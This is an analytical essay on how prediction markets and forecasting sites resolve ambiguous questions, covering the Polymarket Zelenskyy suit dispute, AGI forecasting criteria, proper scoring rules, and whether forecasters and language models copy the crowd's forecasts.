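The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA's voters had decided in May that an outfit similar to the one Zelenskyy wore in June was not a suit. It also cites a menswear expert who told Wired that the June outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. Once the photographs were public, Yes was certain under the technical reading but very unlikely under the everyday one, which required Zelenskyy to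 wear something more conventional before July. The price of Yes had therefore become little more than the chance that the voters would choose the technical reading.

Three rounds of voting followed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Date of dispute | "No suit yet" | "No suit" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | 92.74% | – | 7.26% |
| June 30 | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% |
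| July 4 | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% |

"No suit yet" was the "too early" option, which no longer made sense after June ended. Traders mostly expected these results. Yes never rose above 20 cents in the final period, and CoinGape's *Polymarket Faces Controversy Over A Bet* reports that a vote cut its price from 19 cents to 4. The contract resolved No on July 8.

By then, traders had exchanged $242 million on the question. According to The Defiant, more than 57 percent of this, or about $138 million, came in the last six days. June had already ended, so nothing Zelenskyy did could affect the outcome, and people were trading almost entirely on what the voters would decide.

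The traders who profited had correctly predicted how the voters would rule. Polymarket Guide suggests that many of the loudest Yes supporters were newcomers who didn't know how UMA worked or how it had ruled before. A trader who had studied only the photographs and the dictionary had good reason to buy Yes at 19 cents, and lost the whole stake, while one who knew about the May ruling had good reason to sell.

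Losing traders accused large UMA holders of rigging the vote to protect their own bets. Lambur denied it, and The Defiant found no proof. The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30 percent of the usual turnout, so a majority of 93 percent probably included most of the smaller voters too. An expert could have answered the question either way, so such a lopsided result may mean that voters were following precedent and each other. But the totals would look much the same if nearly all of them sincerely thought it wasn't a suit.

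Critics also noted that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million, far less than the market's volume. This comparison exaggerates the incentive to vote corruptly, because volume includes every resale of the same share. A corrupt voter's potential gain depends on how many shares are outstanding at the end and the price at which the voter could buy them.

### Effects on volume and accuracy

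The evidence is less clear on whether ambiguity attracts traders or drives them away. Mahrous found that contracts naming a source for the answer had roughly six to nine times the volume of those that didn't, before adjusting for topic. Much of this difference may arise because the topics where a source is easy to name also attract more trading. When the model already includes topic, adding all the measures of wording and rule design increases the share of variation in volume it explains by less than 3 percentage points.

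A dispute can generate trading, as it did in the suit market. Losing traders also have more reason to challenge the outcome in a big market, which may explain part of the link between disputes and volume. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that a contract with $345 million at issue stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent".

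The evidence linking unclear rules to disputes is somewhat better. Mahrous compared disputed contracts with undisputed ones on the same topics from the same quarters. The odds of a dispute were 23 percent higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. They were about five times as high for contracts without an identifiable source as for those settled by an automatic feed. These are correlations, and they aren't enough to predict which individual contracts will be disputed.

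Wen and colleagues got a weaker result when they asked language models to predict disputes from the rules alone. On a test set where half the questions had led to disputes, the best model was right 57 percent of the time. They concluded that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports or delays in official confirmation. Mahrous's model had more information, including the topic and the type of source, which probably explains some of the difference. If Wen and colleagues are right, even a carefully worded question is more likely to be disputed when its horizon is longer, because more can happen that its author didn't foresee.

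The effect of ambiguity on accuracy is the least well measured. Studies of accuracy normally score prices against the official ruling. By that standard, the suit market did very well, since a price of 4 cents before a No gives a Brier score of 0.0016. The price was an excellent forecast of the vote, but readers could learn little from it about what Zelenskyy was wearing.

Traders can also misjudge the ruling badly. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on US action in Iran with an April 30 deadline. Traders broadly agreed that an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter didn't meet the criteria, and the price of Yes fell almost to zero, but the contract was resolved as Yes. A standard statistical test of trading skill then classed the people who had bought No as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public information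 about an ambiguous rule. According to the paper, no known method can separate uncertainty about the criteria from trading on better information about the event.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving such markets out. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested a betting strategy that uses language models' forecasts, and excluded a Kalshi market on AI models because the leading rankings could disagree on a given day, so the result would have depended on which ranking the exchange chose. Such exclusions are reasonable in a test of forecasting skill, but the accuracy figures then come from the clearer questions.

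## Which AI questions have unclear or outdated criteria?

The best-known AI questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but people disagree on what AGI means. The Information describes it as an AI system as smart as a person. OpenAI defines it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Some question writers list tests that an AI must pass, others wait for a company to announce AGI, and some on Manifold promise to decide for themselves.

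### Two lists of tests

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users when a single AI system would be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy. The system has to pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. It has to get 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. It has to reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages. And it has to learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

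Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the criteria as of March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, in which the judges choose questions that favor humans. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment. Finally, it must average 90 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many fields, and score 90 percent on the first try on APPS, a coding benchmark.

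| Criterion | Can someone still run it? | Do current models pass? | Who would have to run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner-type Turing test | The contest last took place in 2019, but a similar test would do | Probably | A researcher who can recruit judges |
| Winograd schemas | Yes, the data are public | Very probably | Anyone with access to a model |
| SAT mathematics | Yes, on old papers | Yes on ability, doubtful on training data | Anyone, but only the developer can vouch for the training data |
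| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes, on an emulator | No accepted pass by early 2026 | A developer or hobbyist willing to pay for it |
| Two-hour Turing test | Yes, at some expense | Unknown | An organizer whose design Metaculus's administrators accept |
| Model car | Yes, with that kit or an equivalent | Unknown | A robotics laboratory |
| MMLU | Yes, the data are public | Yes | Anyone with access to a model |
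| APPS | Yes, the data are public | Probably | Anyone with access to a model |

The SAT criterion is outdated. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and a model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more. Current models can clearly do the mathematics. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A strict resolver could still decide that those systems don't meet the SAT criterion because of their training data.

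The system must also be "unified", which means roughly that it can explain its answers and isn't four separate programs combined. The resolver has to judge whether a system qualifies. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, shared a list that credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT (Blockchain.News, *Weak AGI Criteria Debate*, 2026), but the question requires a single model to pass them all. A newer model can presumably do everything the older ones did, but somebody would have to show it. A developer could also meet the criteria by training one network on exactly these tasks, even if it were good at little else.

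Only the Atari game was left on the list. Metaculus has a separate question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, about when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. The median forecast was July 2025 in December 2024, February 2026 in August 2025, and April 2026 in November 2025, so the predicted date moved nine months later in eleven months. One explanation is that the game is still hard for general models. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June 2026, but players can take their time over decisions in Pokémon, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. The other explanation is that a company gains very little by beating a 1984 game under Metaculus's conditions. If so, the question partly measures how much interest there is in doing it.

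Some of these forecasts also put probability on dates that had already passed. In August 2025 the community gave a 25 percent chance that an AI had met the 30-minute criterion before late March of that year. In July 2025 forecasters on a similar question about MMLU put a quarter of their probability on dates before November 2024. These forecasters may have forgotten to update, or they may have thought that a model had already passed and been waiting for someone at Metaculus to notice. In the second case, they were predicting how Metaculus would resolve the question.

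Criteria can also change while a question is open. An older wording of Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, required both a minimum average score on MMLU and at least 75 percent on every subject. The March 2026 text requires only the average.

The long Turing test may be the least likely to happen. Traders debating it on Manifold pointed out that judges could spot an AI because it was too clever or too fast, and that an honest AI would fail by admitting what it was. One of them doubted that anyone would ever hold such a test. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that some system could meet every criterion by 2030, sees an even chance that somebody runs all the tests if so, and expects Metaculus to accept the results with 90 percent probability. She should forecast

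0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

A reader who takes that 36 percent for her view of AI is off by 44 points.

### Where the two medians have gone

Stored copies of the pages show how the community predictions moved. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the probability.

| Date of the copy | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
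| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| After mid-May 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

The first figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), and the last row comes from an undated Metaculus listing that includes a question resolved on data for May 15, 2026. The median for the weak question moved about nine years earlier and then changed little. From July 2025 to mid-2026 it moved four months later, as one would expect if a single awkward test were delaying resolution.

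The general median is harder to explain. It moved more than three years later during 2025, then most of the way back in 2026, including almost two years between mid-March and the latest listing. News of faster AI progress than expected should bring forward the date when a robot assembles a model car, but not obviously by two years in a few months. Forecasters may have been responding to their general sense of how AI was going.

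### When a company has to say it

Other questions depend on a public statement instead of a test. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists a Kalshi contract titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The title refers to achieving AGI, but the contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has done so, and OpenAI is the only source for the ruling. In April 2026, traders paid 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030.

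A company can announce AGI before reaching it or stay quiet after reaching it, so a trader should study the company's reasons for making an announcement. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to attach consequences to reaching AGI. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) mentions that a renegotiated deal removed those clauses. OpenAI could then claim AGI with fewer consequences, which should have raised the price even with no change in the technology. Yes traded at 14 cents in May 2026, about the same as the 11 to 15 percent that The Information had reported from the two exchanges for an announcement in 2026. OpenAI also had less time left to make an announcement, which may have hidden the effect.

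In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the new Astra model qualified as AGI. He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing in which somebody asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

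Polymarket's rule requires OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it has created AGI. Brockman is certainly an official representative. A resolver could say Yes based on the headlines, or No based on his answer about a formal declaration. The rule names OpenAI's own information as the primary source but also allows a consensus of credible reporting, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the rule doesn't say which source prevails if they conflict. A dispute would go to the UMA voters, and their decision would depend little on Astra's capabilities.

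Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI is much stricter about wording. Its rules, reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require the announcement to state explicitly that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and they exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used similar wording several times. In March 2026 he told a podcast host "I think we've achieved AGI" and then hedged (Keegan, *Jensen Huang*). On an August earnings call he said Nvidia had "achieved AGI" and almost immediately called the milestone "senseless" (AInauten, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*). In September he wrote that OpenAI's Astra had reached it (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

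The September post shouldn't count, since the rule covers a company's claim about itself. The August remark fits the wording closely, because the chief executive made it on an official call and used the right verb about the right company. But it is unclear whether a company "officially announces" something when the speaker mentions it in an aside and immediately dismisses it. A year spent studying AI research would not help a trader answer that question.

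Traders also seem to have expected the statement well before Metaculus's forecasters expected the tests. In June 2026 a contract on any company making the announcement before 2029 cost 64 cents, while the Metaculus median for general AI was near the end of 2030. The interest traders give up by tying up their money can't explain the whole gap. If they all agreed and could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a price of 64 cents with two and a half years to go would still mean they thought the announcement was at least 60 percent likely.

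### When the author decides

On Manifold, a question's creator can write rules that leave the resolution largely to their own judgment. One creator opened a question on the year of AGI and said it would follow "the spirit of the question", based on the idea of a drop-in remote worker, an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person working from home. One trader summarized the question as "In what specific year will I think we have achieved unaligned AGI?" The creator asked people not to trade until a growing list of clarifications was complete. The creator was also betting in the market, and promised to explain the reasoning and hand the final decision to someone else if necessary.

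This has an advantage over a list of tests because an attentive author can refuse to resolve the question Yes on a technicality. But it only works if the author is still around. A user called RemNi opened *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of a series of AGI markets, and later deleted the account, which left Manifold's moderators to choose a definition. The moderator collecting views disclosed that he had bet heavily on No. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than a tough Turing test, and joked that he was inclined to pick the Turing test so nobody could accuse him of bias. He thought most traders would object because many had bet No on the understanding that no Turing test would be enough, and a trader on the same page said the same.

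Any definition the moderators chose would move money between people who had read the question differently. The earlier price was a weighted sum over those readings, and the most successful trader might be the one who guessed which moderator would take over.

People have traded on Manifold's *AGI When?* even though its criteria are still a draft. The question has a long definition of an adversarial Turing test, followed by a note that the criteria may change to fit the spirit of the question.

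The oddest case is Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Its creator will wait until Metaculus resolves the general AI question, then judge the system that met the criteria. The answer is No if the creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, and Yes if that seems absurd. In between, the creator may poll a couple of AI safety researchers. The market put Yes at 76 percent, so traders thought a system that passed all of Metaculus's tests would probably not seem like AGI to the creator. Only seven people had traded, and they were predicting a stranger's reaction to an unknown system, so the number is weak evidence about the tests. The creator's worry is still reasonable, because a system could chat for two hours, build the car and pass both benchmarks, yet be unable to run a company.

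### When a vote is the outcome

Contracts on the "best AI model" resolve much sooner and attract far more money. By June 2026 traders had exchanged $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month, according to Struct, compared with $78,000 on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by December. Polymarket has usually settled such contracts using the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by the votes of website visitors who see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer.

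The site turns the votes into ratings on the scale that chess players use. If model A's rating is *d* points higher than model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

If model A leads model B by 10 points, it wins about 51.4 percent of the votes between them. That lead can be enough for first place and a payout of one dollar per share, though few people would notice the difference between the two models in their own work.

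The right way to predict the outcome of these contracts is to predict the opinions of the website's visitors. This is not quite Keynes's beauty contest, in which players predict each other's opinions. A trader benefits more from learning what visitors like, such as a friendly tone or tidy formatting, than from learning which model solves harder problems. She also needs to know when companies will release new models. Readers therefore learn less from the price about which model is best than the contract's title suggests.

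### What happened when questions came due

The AI forecasts that were easiest to settle in 2025 and 2026 concerned events that someone else had already organized. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast of this result as the only hit among the five public forecasts it had settled by September 2026. One of the four misses was a forecast that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025, which takes much more interpretation to judge than an exam score.

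Questions about company statements have mostly resolved No. Metaculus resolved No on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days that GPT-5 was AGI. According to Struct's record of the trades, Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement in 2025 finished with Yes at a tenth of a cent. Such questions are easy to resolve when the company says nothing, but Brockman's briefing is harder to rule on.

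Cotra's experience shows that a question can be unclear even to the person who wrote it. In January 2026 she made ten forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80 percent chance and a harder one about 20 percent. She scored the forecasts in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

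| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Slay the Spire 2 at the level of a practiced top player: not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: not met |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality short film: not met |
| Making games | Simple two-hour visual novel: probably met | Ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic: not met |
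| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: met | Paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

She at first decided that the last forecast had clearly come true, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics and proof-checking software had verified the results. When she posted this, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper, as the wording of her forecast required. She replied that she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and felt that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit".

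By August, AI had done two of the ten tasks on a strict count, or five if the probable, unclear and ambiguous cases are included. Her probabilities implied five for the whole year. A 20 percent forecast earns a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't, so the ruling on that one paper changes her average over ten forecasts by 0.06. Nobody had bet money on the outcome, and she had no reason to bias her answer.

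The birthday party task is also ambiguous, but rewording it would not help, because someone needs to try it and report the result. Fable thought an AI had probably organized one already without anyone documenting it, and Sol thought not. Cotra suspected that it might be possible but would take more effort than it would save.

Cotra also admits that she chose some milestones because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. A question with a clean criterion may therefore resolve Yes before AI has the broader ability that readers care about. Questions on the Metaculus lists could resolve too early or too late, since some of their tests are easy for AI and others may not be run for years.

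### Do forecasters read the title or the rules?

Some people do read the rules. One trader bet on No in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. This trader had read the Metaculus criteria behind the market, whose own rule also required industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached. Frequent forecasters learn to read the criteria because their scores depend on it.

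Other forecasters start from the title rather than the criteria. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader of a list of 2026 questions asked whether the criteria were available anywhere or whether people had to guess. The reader's estimate that an AI-created song would reach the top 20 ranged from 5 to 80 percent, depending on what counted. Another user explained that the rules were one click away. A forecaster who hadn't asked might have entered a number between those two.

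The medians offer a rough test of whether forecasters are applying the criteria for weakly general AI. If they read the rules and thought the Atari game was the only criterion left, their date should be close to the date for the game. In August 2025, the median for learning the game in 30 minutes, which looks harder than learning it in 100 hours, was February 2026. The median for weakly general AI was April 2027, fourteen months later. Careful readers could have reason to predict this gap, since somebody also has to run the other tests on the same system and convince Metaculus. But the gap would also appear if many people were just predicting when AI will seem fairly general. The two questions also had different groups of forecasters, with 61 on the game and 1,674 on weakly general AI.

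A third Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In the latest listing, the median was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030. This is ten months before the median date for general AI, even though a superintelligent system should be able to assemble the model car that the general AI question requires. In October 2025, the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and because the range is so skewed, from 8 to 117 months, the true combined median is probably later. That could explain a ten-month gap more easily than a three-year gap.

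The evidence is consistent with some forecasters predicting how a question will be resolved and others predicting what its title describes, but readers can't tell from the published median how many do each. A site could measure the proportions by showing two random groups the same criteria under different titles. If everyone read the criteria, the two medians would match.

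## Do forecasting sites without trading avoid the problem?

The two AGI medians in the previous section come from Metaculus, where forecasters don't trade contracts, so the day trader who bought the 2035 contract for a quick resale could not do the same there. Metaculus's scoring rules are proper, which means a forecaster should do best by entering her honest forecast of the ruling.

This is broadly right. A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to enter the probability she believes, but it may give her little reason to work out that probability for herself, especially when she can already see the crowd's forecast.

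### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus uses two main versions of its logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, so a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question earns zero. The Peer score compares her with everyone else on the question. It is the average difference between her log score and each of theirs, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

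A forecast stays in effect until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, and the final score is an average over the whole time the question is open. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters 40 percent on the second day, 70 percent on the third and 80 percent on the fifth. Her Baseline scores for the five days are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27.

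Comparing people with one another might seem to bring back the beauty contest, but it doesn't by itself. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is 0.40 and everyone else has entered 0.60. If she enters *p*, her Peer score is 100 × ln(*p*/0.60) for a Yes and 100 × ln((1 − *p*)/0.40) for a No. Her options look like this:

| Her forecast | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No | Expected score, given her belief |
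|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −110 | +69 | −2.4 |
| 0.30 | −69 | +56 | +5.9 |
| 0.40 | −41 | +41 | +8.1 |
| 0.50 | −18 | +22 | +6.1 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She does best by entering 0.40. The other forecasts only subtract an amount she can't change, so they don't affect which forecast is best for her. But she has a reason to keep quiet about what she knows, because she gains when the others are wrong. Metaculus partly offsets this by awarding medals for useful comments.

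When a question resolves early, Metaculus also counts the time left until the scheduled closing date as zero. Long questions need this rule because one like "Will AI do X before 2040?" can resolve Yes in any year but No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution, a forecaster could enter nearly 100 percent in the early years, when only a Yes could end the question, and lower it later. If someone enters 90 percent on a 15-year question and AI does X after three years, her final Baseline score is 17, the average of 85 for three years and zero for the other twelve.

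### Points that arrive in 2040

Forecasters are scored when a question resolves, and medals for accuracy come later still. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* explains that each question belongs to a period of one, two, five, ten or more years and stays there even if it closes early. Otherwise, optimists would look too accurate until the remaining questions resolved. If ten five-year questions each have an even chance of resolving Yes this week, and otherwise resolve No after five years, someone who puts 99 percent on Yes for all of them will have been right on every question that has resolved a week from now. Her misses will only show up after five years.

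This rule is sound, but it means that a forecaster who correctly predicts a breakthrough in 2030 may wait until 2040 or later for a medal. The score is still proper, since the honest forecast is still the best one, but the delay makes the difference between a good forecast and a lazy one matter less to her today. In the table, she gains about eight points by working out that the chance is 0.40 instead of accepting the crowd's 0.60, which may not justify a weekend of reading if the points arrive in 14 years.

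Other rewards come sooner. Metaculus awards medals every year for comments that users upvote and for questions that attract many forecasters, so the author of a popular question about 2040 can earn credit annually before anyone knows the answer. Readers may also admire or cite a forecaster long before she gets a score. These rewards depend on what people think today. Nobody seems to have measured how much they affect forecasts on long-dated questions.

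### Prizes for coming first

A contest that pays only the winner changes the incentive even if the underlying score is proper. Suppose ten people forecast a single question, the best score wins the prize, and all ten believe the chance of Yes is 0.60. If they all enter 0.60, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. A contestant who enters 0.61 instead will win if the answer is Yes, which she thinks has a 60 percent chance. If the others all enter 0.99, she can enter 0.98 and win if the answer is No, which she thinks has a 40 percent chance.

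In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler found that people competing for rank should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. The contestant in the example has to consider what the others will forecast, much like an entrant in Keynes's newspaper competition, except that she wins by differing from them.

Metaculus tournaments share the money more widely. Each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of her total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. The number of questions matters because squaring makes large totals disproportionately valuable, which rewards risk. For example, the forecaster in the table might face many such questions, believing 0.40 on each while everyone else enters 0.60. If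 the rest of the prize calculation is fixed, exaggerating to 0.30 raises her expected prize by nearly half on ten independent questions, but lowers it by about a sixth on a hundred, because luck mostly averages out over that many.

The outcomes of a hundred questions about AI are correlated. If progress is faster than expected, forecasters who leaned toward Yes will do well on most of them. In the extreme case where all hundred questions resolve the same way, exaggerating to 0.30 nearly doubles the expected prize. Metaculus can give less weight to questions it considers highly correlated, which helps if it can identify them.

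In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski and colleagues proposed a single-winner contest in which honest forecasting is still optimal. It holds a lottery on each question and gives one point to the person drawn. Each contestant starts with an equal chance of being drawn, which rises or falls in proportion to the gap between her proper score and the others' average. The person with the most points wins. In the ten-person example, entering 0.61 now slightly lowers the contestant's expected score, and with it her chance of being drawn, instead of giving her a 60 percent chance of winning.

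In a contest with many questions, this guarantee holds only if news about one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. AI questions clearly don't meet this condition either, but the contest still removes the incentive to differ from the crowd for its own sake.

### The safest forecast on the page

On an ordinary long question, a forecaster short of time can get a decent score by copying the community prediction, which is easier than exaggerating. The community prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, and Metaculus acknowledges that it beats most of its contributors.

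Suppose three people have forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent on a question, and the median, 60 percent, is the right probability. A fourth person who enters 60 without reading the question gets a Peer score of 27 if the answer is Yes and zero if it is No, or 16 on average. A commenter on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's earlier blog, described doing something similar on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site. He said he based his forecasts mostly on those of a few strong forecasters and left for seven months, and his score was still well above the median when he returned.

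Copying helps the copier because an average cancels out individual errors. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120. Their average is 90, so the squared error of the group is 100. The three people's own squared errors average 700. The difference of 600 is the variance of their guesses, and this always holds:

average individual error = error of the average + variance of the guesses.

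If everyone now moves halfway toward the average, the guesses become 75, 90 and 105. The average individual squared error falls from 700 to 250, but the group's squared error stays at 100 because the average guess is still 90.

The damage is greater when people copy before contributing anything of their own. Suppose 100 forecasters could each do some research and produce an estimate with an independent error of variance 1. The average of their estimates would have an error variance of 0.01. If only ten do the research and the other 90 copy the average of those ten, readers see a forecast by 100 people that contains the evidence of ten, and its error variance is 0.10, ten times as high. Copying is still a good choice for each copier, because it reduces her own error variance from 1 to 0.10.

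Copying can also keep the aggregate forecast from changing. If 90 people have copied a forecast of 0.40 and the ten researchers then move to 0.60, the unweighted median stays at 0.40. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily gives the researchers more influence, unless the copiers keep re-entering 0.40.

### Experiments on showing people the crowd

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's answers. In Zurich, 144 students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student gave five estimates in a row for each question. On two questions they did not see the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates.

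Students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for each estimate within 10 percent of the truth, and less for estimates up to 40 percent away. They earned nothing for agreeing with or beating each other, so they had a reason to use each other's answers only if they thought it would make their own more accurate.

When students could see other answers, their estimates moved together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and his colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 estimates lay on each side of the true answer and taking the smaller number, which can be at most six. That number fell by about one when students saw others' answers.

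A reader who took the narrow spread of estimates as a sign of reliability would have been misled. But the average was not clearly less accurate, and it improved slightly when students saw the group average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the improvement to the particular questions asked. Most people guessed too low, but a few huge guesses raised the displayed average, so following it moved people toward the truth.

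Their students also answered alone before seeing anything, so the group's first average already included what each of them knew. According to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), recent experiments found that groups vote more wisely if members can revise their votes after seeing other people's independent ones. The paper argues that seeing others' votes makes groups vote less wisely if members don't first answer independently.

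*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a simple mathematical model. It concludes that asking whether influence is good or bad in general makes little sense, because the answer also depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with.

The Good Judgment Project, a large US research program on forecasting led by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, studied real events instead of trivia. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex recalls that the project showed the group's forecast to only some forecasters and also varied whether they could discuss the questions. Tetlock's best-known figure on teamwork is that teams of superforecasters, the project's most accurate participants, beat individual superforecasters by about 23 percent. But teammates share evidence and arguments as well as probabilities, so this result provides little evidence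 about the effect of seeing a probability alone.

### Do people on Metaculus copy?

The best field evidence suggests that copying isn't rampant. In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, Charles Dillon examined 626 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. If later forecasters mostly copied the median, the range covered by the middle half of forecasts should narrow as more people joined, but it was 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 when it had 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of 7.4 points between the 16th and the 32nd forecaster.

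Dillon points out that this doesn't rule out a steady share of copiers. A commenter on his post found that users chose the exact median more often than expected, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five. Dillon also left out forecasts made more than a year ahead, where scores take longest to arrive and copying should be most tempting.

Metaculus tries to prevent copying by hiding the community prediction when a question opens. In 2023 Metaculus said this hidden period usually lasts two to three days, and up to several weeks in some tournaments. A tournament can also make the hidden period count for half or all of a question's coverage, so that latecomers gain little. Three days is about 0.06 percent of the life of a question that stays open for 14 years, so nearly everyone who forecasts it will have seen the community prediction. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard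 based only on the forecasts standing when the hidden period ends, which would reward independent judgment without requiring constant updates.

### When the crowd's forecast is the answer

A site can also ask users to predict each other's answers. A commenter on Slate Star Codex remembered early Metaculus questions that asked for two thirds of the average response to the same question, with the responses hidden. This is Nagel's guessing game with a different fraction.

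A question about what the community prediction for AGI will be next January is less circular but has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2040, but the community's median is 2032 and she thinks upcoming product launches will move that median to 2030. Her honest answer to the January question is 2030, and a proper score rewards her for it within months, long before her own AGI forecast can be scored. If the crowd used all its information well, its current median would be her best answer. She can do better only by spotting news the crowd has missed or by predicting its mistakes.

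Questions about how accurate the crowd will be are different, because real events help decide the answer. In January 2022, Metaculus (2022) asked how much better its Metaculus Prediction would do than the community prediction over a later 365-day period. The Metaculus Prediction, since retired, was an aggregate that gave some users more weight than others. To answer, a forecaster has to consider the quality of the crowd's forecasts, not just guess where they will move.

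### Language models that can see the price

Large numbers of AI systems now make forecasts, and many receive the crowd's answer before giving their own. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its prompts include the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline.

Some models repeat that number. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the forecasts in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the same value. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the figures come from the ForecastBench team.

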